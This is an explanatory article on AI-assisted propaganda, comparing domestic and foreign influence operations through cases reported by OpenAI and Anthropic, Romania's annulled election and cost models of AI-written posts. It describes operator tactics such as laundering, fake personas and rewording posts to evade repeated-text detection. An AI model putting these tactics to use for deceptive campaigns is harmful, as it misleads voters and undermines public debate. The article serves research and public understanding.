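# AI-assisted propaganda and the difference between domestic and foreign influence operations

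## Propaganda, misinformation and influence operations

Propaganda is communication intended to move a public towards the sender's political goal. Governments, parties, companies and private citizens produce it as posters, speeches, news articles, videos or social media posts, and it can be true or false. AI-assisted propaganda is written, translated, illustrated or spread with the help of artificial intelligence, usually a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since late 2023, researchers and AI companies have traced its use to operators in Russia, China, Iran and Israel. Most of those operators targeted people in other countries, but a ruling party, lobby group or private citizen can use the same tools at home.

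### The main terms

In *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, Nimmo and Hutchins (2023) found that some frameworks refer to disinformation and others to information operations, malinformation or influence operations. They noted that writers often use these terms interchangeably, even where their meanings differ.

Misinformation is a false or misleading claim, whatever the intent of the person spreading it. It is also disinformation if that person knows it is false or misleading. A claim that starts as disinformation can therefore become an honest error when people who believe it repeat it.

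The sender's purpose makes a message propaganda, whether or not its claims are true. *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) uses the definition by communication scholars Garth Jowett and Victoria O'Donnell, who call propaganda a "deliberate, systematic attempt to shape perceptions, manipulate cognitions, and direct behavior" to the propagandist's ends. The paper also distinguishes propaganda from misinformation, which a fact-checker can test against what is known. Propaganda often works by selecting convenient facts and presenting them through loaded language, appeals to fear or "flag-waving" (appeals to national or group feeling), so an article can be propaganda even if every sentence passes a fact-check.

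An influence operation is an organised effort to shape opinion or political outcomes. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert operations as "deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or influence political outcomes" by actors who conceal their identity or intentions. This definition does not mention nationality. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI models will assist such work, uses a narrower definition of an information operation that includes only activity by one state aimed at the public of another. This excludes a government that uses fake accounts to manipulate its own voters, so any comparison of domestic with foreign operations needs the broader definition.

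A hypothetical example shows how propaganda, misinformation and disinformation differ. Suppose a country is about to vote on whether to build a dam. The government puts up posters that accurately say the dam will create 4,000 jobs but don't mention the eleven villages it will flood. The posters are propaganda, even though they contain nothing false. A retired teacher misreads a table in the planning documents and tells her neighbours that water bills will double, so that they can budget for it. She has spread misinformation, but she believes what she says and has no political aim. A campaigner against the dam knows her claim is false but repeats it to win votes, which makes it both disinformation and propaganda when he says it.

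If a cement company pays an agency to run sixty social media accounts in the names of farmers who do not exist, that is a covert influence operation, even if the accounts post only accurate figures about irrigation, because readers think they are hearing from farmers. It is also astroturfing, the practice of making paid or centrally written messages look like spontaneous public opinion. The Carnegie Endowment's *What Makes An Influence Operation Malign* proposes three separate criteria for judging an operation: how open it is about its origins, the quality of its content and what it calls on people to do.

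### The stages of an operation

Nimmo and Hutchins divide online operations, from political interference to fraud, into a chain of ten links, and note that not every operator goes through all of them. Five broader stages are enough to examine what AI changes: choosing an aim and an audience, writing, building accounts or outlets, distribution, and pick-up by real people and media. A false story from autumn 2023 went through all five stages. It claimed that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had spent $1.1 million at a Cartier shop in New York while her husband was asking the United Nations for help. Linvill and Warren (2023) reconstructed the operation almost day by day in *Infektion's Evolution*.

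Linvill and Warren judged that the aim was to weaken Western support for Ukraine. The story suited people who already suspected that Ukrainian leaders were stealing aid money.

Writing, in the broad sense, includes anything the audience will read or watch. In this case it was a video in which a young woman posing as a fired Cartier intern held up what she said was the receipt. The Italian news site Open later identified her as a student and salon manager living in Saint Petersburg.

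Operators then need somewhere to publish the content and someone to vouch for it. They buy or create accounts, give them names, photographs and biographies, and sometimes build whole publications. The Cartier video went up on 30 September on a YouTube account that had never posted anything else. The operators already had a more elaborate outlet, DC Weekly, a website that posed as a Washington newspaper and listed seventeen journalists. Linvill and Warren could not establish that any of them was genuine. Inventing an institution serves the same purpose. In August 2026 OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts originating in Russia whose users were promoting the "International Burke Institute", a self-described community of experts in Israel.

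Distribution means putting content in front of people. On 2 October a news site in Burkina Faso ran the Cartier story, and within hours at least four other African sites had published it, with the video as their only evidence. One of them, the Nigerian site *The Nation*, listed it beside other sponsored content. The next day an account named "Woke Martin", whose 306 followers were all shell accounts, repeatedly posted the Nigerian version in replies to right-leaning influencers. This is called laundering, which means passing a claim through intermediaries so that its source looks independent or local. At this stage the operator is still responsible for all the distribution, so Nimmo and Hutchins use "engagement" for any attempt to reach outsiders, successful or not. They cite a Chinese network, Spamouflage, that posted under popular hashtags and typically got no response from anyone outside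 the network.

Pick-up begins when people outside the operation share the content. One of the influencers whom Woke Martin had pestered shared the Cartier story on 4 October, and the thread drew nearly 750,000 views. English-language posts on X spread the story well over 20,000 times. Professional media were harder to win over. By 5 October mainstream Western outlets were already fact-checking the claim, and Linvill and Warren found only one publication with an apparent American readership that carried it as news. That was DC Weekly, an imitation newspaper the operators supplied because they had not persuaded a credible American one to print the story.

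An operator with money and staff can complete the first four stages alone. Pick-up depends on strangers, though operators try to simulate it, for instance by having one set of fake accounts reply admiringly to another.

### The Breakout Scale

Investigators who find an operation want to know quickly whether it matters. They most often use the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, in 2020. It sorts operations into six categories by how far their content has spread. The definitions below follow Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*, and the right-hand column applies them to the invented farmers and their dam.

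| Category | Definition | The invented farmers |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Posts circulate in a single Facebook group of dam supporters |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | The same supporters share the posts on X as well, or the posts stay on Facebook but reach anglers and church groups |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Anglers, church groups and supporters pass the posts around on Facebook, X and TikTok |
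| Four | Mainstream media amplify the content | A national newspaper quotes one of the "farmers" |
| Five | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people amplify it | A candidate for president reads a post aloud at a rally |
| Six | The operation triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | The ministry rewrites its irrigation plan in reply |

The Breakout Scale measures how far an influence operation spreads because outsiders can observe this. Investigators rarely know what an operation was meant to achieve and cannot interview its readers. But they can count the platforms and communities a post reaches and the times newspapers quote it, starting from the day it appears, and colleagues can repeat the count. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) presents the scale as a way to gauge impact without measuring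 changes in the targeted people's behaviour.

Assigning a category still requires judgement. The Cartier story spread across X, TikTok and YouTube in several languages, which puts it in at least Category Three. More than three dozen Russian news sources also carried it. Whether that raises it to Category Four depends on whether state-owned outlets count as mainstream media when the state is the likely sponsor. Category Six is also an odd mix of criteria, since a call for violence qualifies by its content even if hardly anyone sees it.

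The larger limitation is that an operation can reach a high category without changing anyone's mind. Linvill and Warren found that the Cartier story travelled mostly in communities already inclined to believe it, and a million views among people who are already convinced may persuade nobody. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact* leaves open whether "impact" should mean online reach, real-world outcomes or shifts in attitudes and behaviour. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) defines influence most strictly, as a change in behaviour compared with what people would probably have done without the operation. Experimenters measure something similar by showing a message to one group and not to another. If 45 per cent of the readers then agree with its claim, against 40 per cent of the comparison group, the persuasion effect is five percentage points, a figure that cannot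 be calculated from the number of platforms an operation reached.

The Breakout Scale can also score an effective operation too low. Some operators want a few lasting relationships more than a wide audience, and may spend months as trusted members of one online community. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes this criticism and cites a firm that ran fake personas for paying clients, a case reported in April 2025 by Anthropic, the company behind Claude. Anthropic itself called for new measures to use alongside the scale. A low category is good evidence that a campaign did not go viral, but weaker evidence that it did not achieve its operators' aims.

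### Large language models and their first reported use

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Its developers train it further to follow instructions, so a user can ask in ordinary language for a news article, a translation or forty comments in the voice of an angry Texan, and get them in seconds. On its own, the model only produces text. Publishing that text requires accounts, websites and software, which people can provide themselves or have operated for them by a larger automated system that uses the model to write.

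Covert influence operations used AI-generated images before AI-generated text. In *Threat Actors are Interested in Generative AI, but Use Remains Limited*, Cantos, Riddell and Revelli (2023) reported for the security firm Mandiant that operations had used computer-generated faces as profile photographs since 2019. As of 17 August 2023, the firm had not observed an operation using a language model, but networks of fake accounts were already using them for other purposes. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers identify false Twitter personas likely powered by ChatGPT* describes 1,140 such accounts, all apparently promoting cryptocurrency and similar products.

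Two reports from December 2023 are among the earliest to describe covert political operators writing with a language model, and both date the start of this use to September 2023. Linvill and Warren found that from 20 September DC Weekly was publishing more than a hundred stories a day that a model had apparently rewritten from Fox News, often in a more cynical tone. One story ended with a note naming OpenAI's GPT-3 as its author. *Hey, fellow humans!* (Thomas, 2023) described at least 64 accounts on X that posed mostly as ordinary Americans and accused the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny of secretly serving the Kremlin. The accounts seem to have switched to ChatGPT around 26 September. Thomas could not establish who ran them, although their posting hours matched a working day in Moscow.

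Careless mistakes exposed both campaigns. An account in the Navalny network posted ChatGPT's refusal to write harassment as if it were a reply, and some DC Weekly articles ended by repeating the instructions used to generate them. Linvill and Warren estimated that fewer than 1% of the site's stories contained such a slip. More careful operators may well have started earlier without anyone noticing, so September 2023 is only the latest plausible starting date.

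OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) announced the removal of five operations, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and a commercial firm in Israel. The operators had used the company's models at nearly every stage of their work, including researching social media activity, writing comments and articles, inventing names and biographies for accounts, and debugging a program that posted on Telegram. But the operations spread little. One Russian network stayed in Category One of the Breakout Scale, and none of the five rose above Category Two. OpenAI's fuller account, *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), distinguished between "effort and effect" because the volume of posts had risen with no sign that more real people responded. OpenAI has an interest in finding that misuse of its product did little harm, but the categories rest on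 public posts that others can check. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may now use different companies' models at different points in the same job.

A forecast by Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and his co-authors, reported by CyberScoop, listed three requirements for an AI-assisted influence operation: a model has to exist, the operators have to get access to it, and they have to distribute its output to someone who will read it. Almost anyone can now get a capable model, but operators must still find readers who are open to persuasion, so it is unclear how much difference easily produced content makes. People may also listen to a neighbour, a party leader or a national newspaper but not to a foreign government. If so, misinformation from inside a country could do more harm than anything sent from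 abroad.

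## What makes an operation domestic or foreign

The sixty invented farmers of the dam campaign would look purely domestic to a voter even if foreigners funded them or wrote their posts. If the cement company that pays for them belonged to investors in a neighbouring country, citizens would be using foreign money to influence their compatriots. If a party in the country's parliament hired an agency abroad, foreigners would be writing the posts for a domestic client.

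### Four tests

An operation may be called foreign because of where its operators are, who directs and pays them, who the messages appear to come from, or which public they target. Usually the operators, their backers and the apparent source are all from the same country. If a party's staff post under the party's name to their own country's voters, the operation is entirely domestic. A state broadcaster addressing another country's public under its own logo is foreign in every respect except its audience. Covert operators have reasons to break this pattern, and commercial operators often break it unintentionally.

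The actual origin of an operation is the country of the people who direct and pay for it, wherever the operators work. Investigators often learn the operators' location first, but it is a poor guide to who is in control, because a government can hire residents of the country it wants to influence and a political party can use a contractor overseas. The actual origin is mixed if the people who direct the operation and those who pay for it are in different countries, and unknown if nobody can identify them. In either case, guessing from the operators' location does not give a better answer.

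Perceived origin is the country the audience believes a message comes from. It can differ from the origin an operator claims, because readers may not believe the claim. Some readers may think a fake Texan is real while others suspect a Russian, and readers may mistake a real Texan with unpopular opinions for a bot. Perceived origin also differs from perceived legitimacy, since people can distrust a compatriot and rely on a foreign broadcaster.

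An influence operation is domestic if it actually originates in the country whose people it targets, and foreign otherwise. It seems domestic if those people believe it originates there. One organisation can therefore run both domestic and foreign operations from one office, depending on whom each operation targets.

### Nine cases from one company

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations whose operators used Claude. The company stopped them between December 2025 and August 2026. The table shows what Anthropic found on each test and how it graded each operation on the Breakout Scale.

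| Operation | Where the operators sit | Who directs and pays | Voice | Target public | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio operation in the Central African Republic | Bangui, the capital | Russian state, through an influence branch of the Wagner mercenary group | A Central African radio station | Central Africans | Four |
| French advertising firm with about 70 fake news sites | France | Unknown clients | Independent local newsrooms | Readers on six continents, chiefly in the US, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo | Two |
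| Turkish technology firm's election platform | Turkey | Unknown client | A Malaysian news site and about 1,000 fake accounts | Malaysian voters | Two |
| Russian state-media desks | Not stated | Russian state media | Partly the outlets' own names, partly channels that looked independent | Moldovans, Latin Americans, Africans and a global audience | Not stated |
| Iranian institutions | Iran | Three state-aligned propaganda bodies | Foreign writers, independent outlets, ordinary citizens | Iranians and foreign publics | Three |
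| Bangladeshi fake-news operator | Bangladesh | No backer found | Bengali news reports | Rural supporters of one party | Three |
| Iranian exile movement | Not stated | People working for the movement's media; central control likely but unconfirmed | A real activist, average Iranians, neutral news pages | Iranians at home and abroad | Two |
| Kenyan astroturfing | Kenya | Unknown, plausibly close to the ruling coalition | Ordinary Kenyans | Kenyan voters | One |
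| UAE-directed campaign | Not stated | Officials of the United Arab Emirates | Influencers, human rights groups, Sudanese witnesses | UN Human Rights Council and social media users | Three |

Only the Bangladeshi and Kenyan cases look domestic on every test that Anthropic could apply, and Anthropic did not identify anyone paying for either operation. The Bangladeshi operator worked from Gaibandha District and produced at least 300 invented stories for villagers with limited literacy. The stories supported the Awami League, the party that lost power in the 2024 uprising. The Kenyan operator generated posts in batches of fifty. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election.

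An operation can be run from inside the country it targets but controlled from abroad, as in one case in the Central African Republic. A Russian speaker in Bangui prepared daily content for Radio Lengo Songo, which the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner says the Wagner Group created and funded in 2017. Anthropic linked this person to the Wagner influence branch that Russia's foreign intelligence service is thought to have taken over in 2023. The operator also used Claude to write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". Listeners heard a local station, so they probably thought the content was Central African, although its actual origin was Russian.

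Much of that content supported the Central African government, but the other cases show that who benefits from an operation is not a reliable guide to who sponsored it. Some of the Bangladeshi stories suited Indian interests, yet Anthropic found no sign that any state had directed or funded them. Someone using the Turkish platform requested a million artificial views for the Malaysian prime minister's account, but that does not establish that the prime minister's office was a client. Supporters, contractors looking for business and foreign governments can all promote a politician who hasn't asked them to.

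The French and Turkish cases are examples of influence-as-a-service, in which private firms sell influence operations to clients. Anthropic traced the French network to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency. The network had published at least 8,913 articles in about twenty languages under the names of invented journalists. It sometimes rewrote one news story in opposite political directions for different audiences, which is more typical of a business with several customers than of a political movement. The Turkish firm, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, sold a platform that combined census data and voter records for all 222 Malaysian constituencies with fake accounts and invented dossiers on government critics. It was also seeking a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

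When a firm runs an influence operation for a client, the operators' location may not show where the operation originated. The French network published 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, most of them favourable to its government's position in the conflict with Rwanda. Anthropic suspected that one or more customers with an interest in that conflict were behind the articles, but it could not identify them and found no evidence of government direction. If a Congolese politician paid, the articles were a domestic operation when Congolese people read them and a foreign one when Americans did. If a foreign mining company paid, they were foreign to both audiences. In either case, French people may have done all the work. This arrangement gives clients deniability, and investigators who identify only the agency's location will attribute the operation to the wrong country.

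The exile movement exposes a weakness in the definition of actual origin. Anthropic linked the campaign to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition group, and its political front. Operators had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, adopt his writing style and hold political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The campaign is domestic by nationality, because Iranians are addressing Iranians, but foreign by residence, because an organisation abroad is intervening in Iran. The Iranian authorities would surely call it foreign. For exile groups it is better to give both answers, because the choice between them usually depends on whether the speaker thinks the exiles are entitled to take part in the country's politics.

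These nine operations can't establish whether domestic or foreign operations do better. Anthropic chose them because they were notable or new, and writes that they "aren't typical misuse". It sees only the Claude users it catches, sometimes with outside help. Investigators of Wagner alerted it to the Central African operation, and OpenAI alerted it to the Kenyan one. The mix of countries therefore depends partly on whom other investigators were already watching. Anthropic also stopped several operations before they built an audience, so their low grades partly reflect how quickly it acted.

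Even if the sample were fair, the grades would not resolve the question. The two clearly domestic cases received One and Three, while the clearly foreign ones ranged from Two to Four. The Four went to an operation with its own FM station, and Anthropic found the widest real audiences where state media distributed the material. A government broadcasting to its own citizens would have the same advantage, so the high grade may reflect access to broadcasting more than foreign origin. The line between Two and Three is also uncertain. The Bangladeshi videos received a Three because they appeared on many channels across three platforms, although Anthropic found no evidence of an audience beyond those channels. The Malaysian campaign also used several platforms without reaching genuine communities, but it received a Two.

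### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with nearly 23 per cent of the vote. Two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the result. According to the Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia's Digital Trace in Romania's Political Crisis*, the court cited opaque use of digital technology and AI, and violations that it attributed to "state actors". Other Romanian authorities identified the state behind them as Russia, which denied meddling.

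Romania is a hard case because voters encountered several campaigns at once, all of which appeared to come from Romanians. The campaigns differed in where their operators were based and who paid them, but voters could not see these differences.

The evidence for a Russian campaign has become much stronger since the annulment. In spring 2025 VSquare, an investigative outlet, wrote that nobody had yet proved the Russian influence the intelligence services had alluded to. Romania Insider's *Romania's cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025) reports that in September the general prosecutor, Alex Florența, announced that investigators had identified four companies with clear links to Russia, some of them established there, that targeted Romanians during the election campaign.

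Green European Journal's *The unfinished story of Romania's annulled election* reports the prosecutors' allegation that the companies used more than 2,000 Facebook pages, along with AI-generated content, imitation news sites and advertisements dressed as articles, to find people receptive to anti-government messages. Closer to polling day, the same pages turned to supporting Georgescu. By the prosecutors' account, the campaign originated abroad but sounded domestic. The corporate links to Russia are good grounds for suspecting the Russian state, but they don't document an order from it.

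Money from a Romanian party also ended up helping Georgescu. Kroet (2024), in *Romanian centre-right party's TikTok campaign used for far-right win*, relayed findings from the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop.ro, which cited a source in the tax authority. The National Liberal Party had hired an agency, Kensington Communication, to run a TikTok campaign. Some 130 influencers received a script about the qualities a future president should have, and their videos drew 2.4 million views. The script did not name a candidate, but some of the influencers wrote "Calin Georgescu" in the comments.

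Romania's National Liberal Party (PNL), a mainstream party, paid for TikTok videos that helped an opponent, Călin Georgescu. bne IntelliNews' *Romanian liberals orchestrated Georgescu campaign funding, investigation reveals* describes the original plan as an indirect appeal to vote for pro-Western candidates. The campaign's hashtag, meaning "balance and seriousness", became "balance and verticality" on the platform that passed the job to influencers, and Georgescu's supporters took up the new version. Kensington, the agency that ran the campaign, denies promoting Georgescu and says the hashtag changed without its involvement, according to SpotMedia's *The company that carried out PNL's TikTok campaigns denies promoting Călin Georgescu*.

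The domestic intelligence service, SRI (2024), listed posts with the second hashtag as indirect promotion of Georgescu. The interior ministry, MAI, counted about 130 TikTok accounts that used it, most of which did not mark their videos as paid. Part of what looked like a hidden campaign for Georgescu was thus a campaign that a rival party had bought. MAI also wrote that it had found no artificial amplification on TikTok up to polling day, and that the surge to hundreds of millions of views came afterwards. The court reviewed the services' reports, which the president had declassified on 4 December, according to PISM's *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election*.

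Romania Insider's *TikTok reports on intense fraudulent activity related to elections in Romania* describes a network of 27,217 accounts that posted comments in favour of Georgescu and a far-right party, the Alliance for the Union of Romanians. TikTok (2024) assessed that somebody had paid a seller of fake engagement to post the comments, but it did not know who the buyer was or which country they were in. The accounts had about three followers each on average, so the comments reached readers mainly through other people's videos. TikTok also removed twelve accounts run from Romania in support of another candidate, Mircea Geoană, and 68 run from Moldova.

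Nicușor Dan, who won the repeated election in May 2025, has given accounts of the affair that seem to conflict. That autumn, Dumitrescu, in *Romania has solid proof of Russian involvement in presidential campaign, president says*, reported that Dan believed the authorities finally had firm evidence against Russia, and also reported an estimate that Georgescu had benefited from €20 million in undeclared money. On 27 November 2026, Dan said that Russian influence was not the reason for the annulment. The reasons were opaque campaign financing and promotion, and the abuse of social media, according to Nitu (2026), in *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*. Dan then clarified that he was making only a legal point and did not mean that Russia hadn't tried to interfere (ACTMedia, *Decision to annul elections was not based directly on Russian interference*, 2026).

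The two positions are compatible, because a court can object to hidden money without knowing the nationality of the person who hid it. But most people outside Romania have understood the annulment as a response to a foreign attack, while the president's account of its legal basis would apply equally to an undeclared Romanian donor. Dan promised a full official report on the annulment, but Digi24's *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024 și niciun raport* (2026) noted on 6 December 2026 that none had appeared two years after the annulment.

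A criminal trial is unlikely to fill the gap. Prosecutors charged Georgescu in September 2025, but The Irish Times' *Romanian prosecutors charge pro-Russian former presidential candidate* (2025) reports that the alleged conspiracy, a plan for violent protests, dates from after the annulment. No one has shown how many votes any of the campaigns moved. Green European Journal notes that neither the court nor the prosecutors demonstrated an effect on the result, and it quotes analysts who attribute much of Georgescu's support to inequality and anger at the established parties. Romania is good evidence that Russian-linked firms intervened in an election and that domestic money was mixed up in the same activity, but it can't show which of the two persuaded more people.

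### A Chinese operation against critics at home and abroad

In Romania, many sponsors targeted one public. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes the reverse, a single sponsor with more than one target public. The company banned a ChatGPT user whom it linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user had been editing progress reports on what they called "cyber special operations", which aimed to silence or discredit critics of the Chinese government, both in China and elsewhere.

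Most of what OpenAI knows about the programme's size comes from those progress reports, and officials have reason to exaggerate when they write to their superiors. One report claimed 300 operators in a single province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The user described millions of posts on Chinese networks such as Weibo and WeChat, and tens of thousands on more than 300 foreign platforms. If those figures are even roughly right, most of the posting was domestic.

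The work inside China went well beyond posting. The user described the arrest and interrogation of a young woman suspected of a pro-Taiwan tweet, and explained how officers might make false accusations against a suspect to an employer or landlord. The operators had no police powers abroad, so they impersonated officials who had authority there. According to the user, they once posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that the dissident's public statements had broken the law.

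Japan was a more conventional foreign target. In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, soon to be prime minister, who had criticised the human rights situation in Inner Mongolia. The user proposed, among other things, sending Japanese politicians complaints from invented foreign residents, and using fake accounts and recruited local users to apply online pressure over the cost of living. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, carried out without ChatGPT's help.

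OpenAI searched for the hashtags in that report and found them in small numbers on several platforms. No version of the campaign's YouTube video had more than four views by late November, and the most successful image on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views. OpenAI acknowledges that its search was probably incomplete, since the user complained that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. Still, the campaign seems to have reached almost nobody in Japan. The harassment of dissidents may have done more harm. The user claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up, although three of the targeted accounts were still active at the end of November.

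A single account on X shows how closely the two kinds of work were connected. In January 2025 it insulted Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li, and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. It posted nothing more until November, when it accused Takaichi of warmongering. The cross-border definition in *InfoOps Bench* would include the posts about Takaichi but leave out the same programme's work on Chinese networks. The operation's origin never changed, but it was domestic when it addressed people in China and foreign when it addressed people in Japan, so any count of domestic and foreign operations would have to include it in both categories.

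### Which test to use

Perceived origin is the right test for questions about belief, because readers can react only to what they think they know about a source. One of the Russian cases comes close to a natural experiment. Anthropic found a contractor who wrote for Sputnik en Español, an openly Russian outlet, and also supplied a Telegram channel that passed for independent local commentary. Both had the same actual origin, so if Latin American readers trusted the channel more, the reason would have to be what they believed about it or who its readers were. Anthropic did not measure trust, but a study of belief needs this kind of comparison.

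Speakers can also be accused of foreign ties, whether or not those ties exist. The Bangladeshi operator invented stories accusing the Awami League's opponents of being foreign agents. In Romania, Georgescu has claimed that the judges acted together with the European Union, turning the charge of foreign interference against the people who first made it. Accusations like these can take away a domestic speaker's advantage of being local.

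Legal and diplomatic responses depend on an operation's actual origin. A government that wants to expel diplomats or impose sanctions has to know who gave the orders, and a ban on foreign campaign money applies to whoever pays, even if the influencers are local. In the Romanian case, TikTok could delete 27,217 accounts, but it failed to identify who bought the comments, so nobody could hold the sponsor responsible. Disclosure rules are a partial exception, since they can penalise hidden spending whatever the spender's nationality. The operators' location matters for a more practical reason, because it determines which country's police can question them.

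The choice of test also affects the argument that misinformation from inside a country does more damage than foreign operations. If Central Africans trusted Radio Lengo Songo because they thought it was their own, its influence is evidence both of the power of a local voice and of what a foreign government can achieve by using one.

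## What AI makes cheaper and what it does not

AI has made some parts of an influence operation almost free but has barely reduced the cost of others, which now account for most of the total. Claude could help the Russian operator in Bangui prepare each day's radio content, but the audience came from Radio Lengo Songo, a real station that the Wagner Group had set up years earlier.

### Musser's 2023 cost model

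When language models were new, experts disagreed about whether they would save propagandists any money. Somebody would have to check the model's output, and the people who write fake comments for a living already earned very little. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, tried to calculate the answer. The paper compares workers who write short social media posts themselves with workers who read a model's drafts and approve the usable ones. It uses these variables:

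| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| w | Hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 |
| L | Posts a worker writes in an hour | 5 to 25 |
| α | How many times faster a worker can generate and review a draft than write a post | 2 to 10 |
| p | Share of drafts that are usable, perhaps after a light edit | 0 to 1 |
| IC | Cost of running the model for one draft | $0.0006 to $0.024 |

The wages and working speeds come from press reports on Russian operations. In one, a reporter from the Saint Petersburg outlet *Fontanka* got a job offer from Cyber Front Z, an organisation that expected its staff to write 200 comments a shift.

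A handwritten post costs w/L. A worker with a model gets through αL drafts an hour, so each draft costs w/(αL) in wages plus IC for the model. Only a share p of the drafts is usable, so a usable post costs

(w/(αL) + IC) / p

The model saves money when this cost is less than w/L. Because IC is tiny compared with wages, the condition is roughly α > 1/p. For example, if reviewing is four times as fast as writing, the model saves money once more than one draft in four is usable.

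Musser ran the calculation on 10,000 random combinations of values from these ranges. A post written by a person cost 44 cents on average, and using the model began to save money once about 25 per cent of its drafts were usable, with a 95 per cent interval of 12 to 51 per cent. If three-quarters were usable, the cost per post fell by about two-thirds. That would save around $3 million across ten million posts, though the interval runs from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Only three countries, Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, had exceeded ten million posts in the data Twitter released on state-linked campaigns up to 2021.

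These figures are rough. Musser took the range for α from studies of programmers using tools that suggest code, because nobody had timed propagandists. Almost all the uncertainty about the 25 per cent threshold comes from α. A propagandist can also paste one message into a thousand posts, which costs almost nothing with or without AI. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* calls this "CopyPasta" and considers what happens when a model rewords the message each time. Musser argues that the reported output per shift already reflects such shortcuts. Investigators often recognise an operation by its repeated text, so rewording makes it harder to detect even where it saves no money.

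### The same calculation at 2026 prices

Suppose a campaign needs 100,000 posts. At the midpoints of Musser's ranges, workers earn $5.47 an hour, write 15 posts an hour and review AI-written drafts six times as fast as they write posts. The example also assumes that three-quarters of the drafts are usable and that each contains 40 tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies charge for text.

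In 2023 GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model, cost $60 per million tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists a starting price of 50 cents per million output tokens for the company's small, fast model. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* that the model's predecessor had cost ten times as much a year earlier.

| Method | Wages | Model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers write every post | $36,500 | $0 | $36,500 |
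| GPT-4 at its 2023 price, with human review | $8,100 | $320 | $8,420 |
| Haiku 5.5 at its 2026 price, with human review | $8,100 | $3 | $8,103 |
| Haiku 5.5 at its 2026 price, without review | $0 | $3 | $3 |

The price of a token fell 120-fold between the second row and the third, but the total fell by less than 4 per cent. The $3 is somewhat too low because it leaves out the reasoning text that Haiku 5.5 generates before it answers, which customers also pay for. If each draft used 1,000 tokens, the model would cost $67, still less than 1 per cent of the total.

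The research group Epoch AI estimates that the price of a fixed level of AI performance is falling 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). In January 2025, for example, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science, and less than 18 months later it cost four hundredths of a cent. Three years of 13-fold falls would reduce GPT-4's $320 to about 15 cents. That is less than the bill for Haiku 5.5, a much more capable model than the GPT-4 of 2023.

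The estimate is only a loose guide to the price of propaganda. It is based on tests of mathematics, science and games, and Roodman and Bye found that prices fall more slowly a couple of years after models first reach a given level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of the yearly price decline that range from about threefold to a thousandfold, depending on the test and the level. The disagreement hardly matters for this campaign, since a free model would save the operators only another $3.

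Better models can still reduce the wage bill, because more of their drafts are usable. If every draft were usable, review would cost about $6,100 instead of $8,100. The cost would fall drastically only if nobody read the drafts, and then a quarter of what the campaign published would be unfit for its purpose.

Musser's model also leaves out distribution, and the paper notes that maintaining a large network of accounts often costs more than producing its content. As a hypothetical example, if each account publishes 100 posts before the platform removes it, and replacing it costs $5 including labour, the campaign needs 1,000 accounts to publish 100,000 posts and spends $5,000 on them. Even at ten cents an account, it would spend $100, more than thirty times the $3 spent on the language model.

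### DC Weekly before and after AI

Musser's calculation is theoretical, but DC Weekly, the imitation Washington newspaper that carried the Cartier story, provides some practical evidence because it operated for months without AI before starting to use it. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected a nearly complete record of its output and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

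They dated the switch by comparing DC Weekly's articles with their sources. Before 20 September 2023, every story was copied from another site, mostly the right-wing Gateway Pundit or the Russian state outlet RT, sometimes with the original outlet's name replaced. From that day, searches for the site's sentences found no match. But many stories still had the same facts, quotations and pictures as articles published elsewhere on the same day, so a person or a program was rewriting them. The note naming GPT-3 appeared in a story published on the first day of the change.

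After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Its output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before the drop as their baseline, which guards against exaggerating the increase.

A larger supply of suitable material explains this growth better than cheaper writing does. Cheaper writing can't fully explain it, because DC Weekly had previously copied its articles, and copying costs almost nothing. But the few highly partisan sites it copied from published a limited number of stories on a limited range of subjects. With a model, the operators could use far more sources, because they could take a Fox News report or a Russian-language article and give it the tone they wanted.

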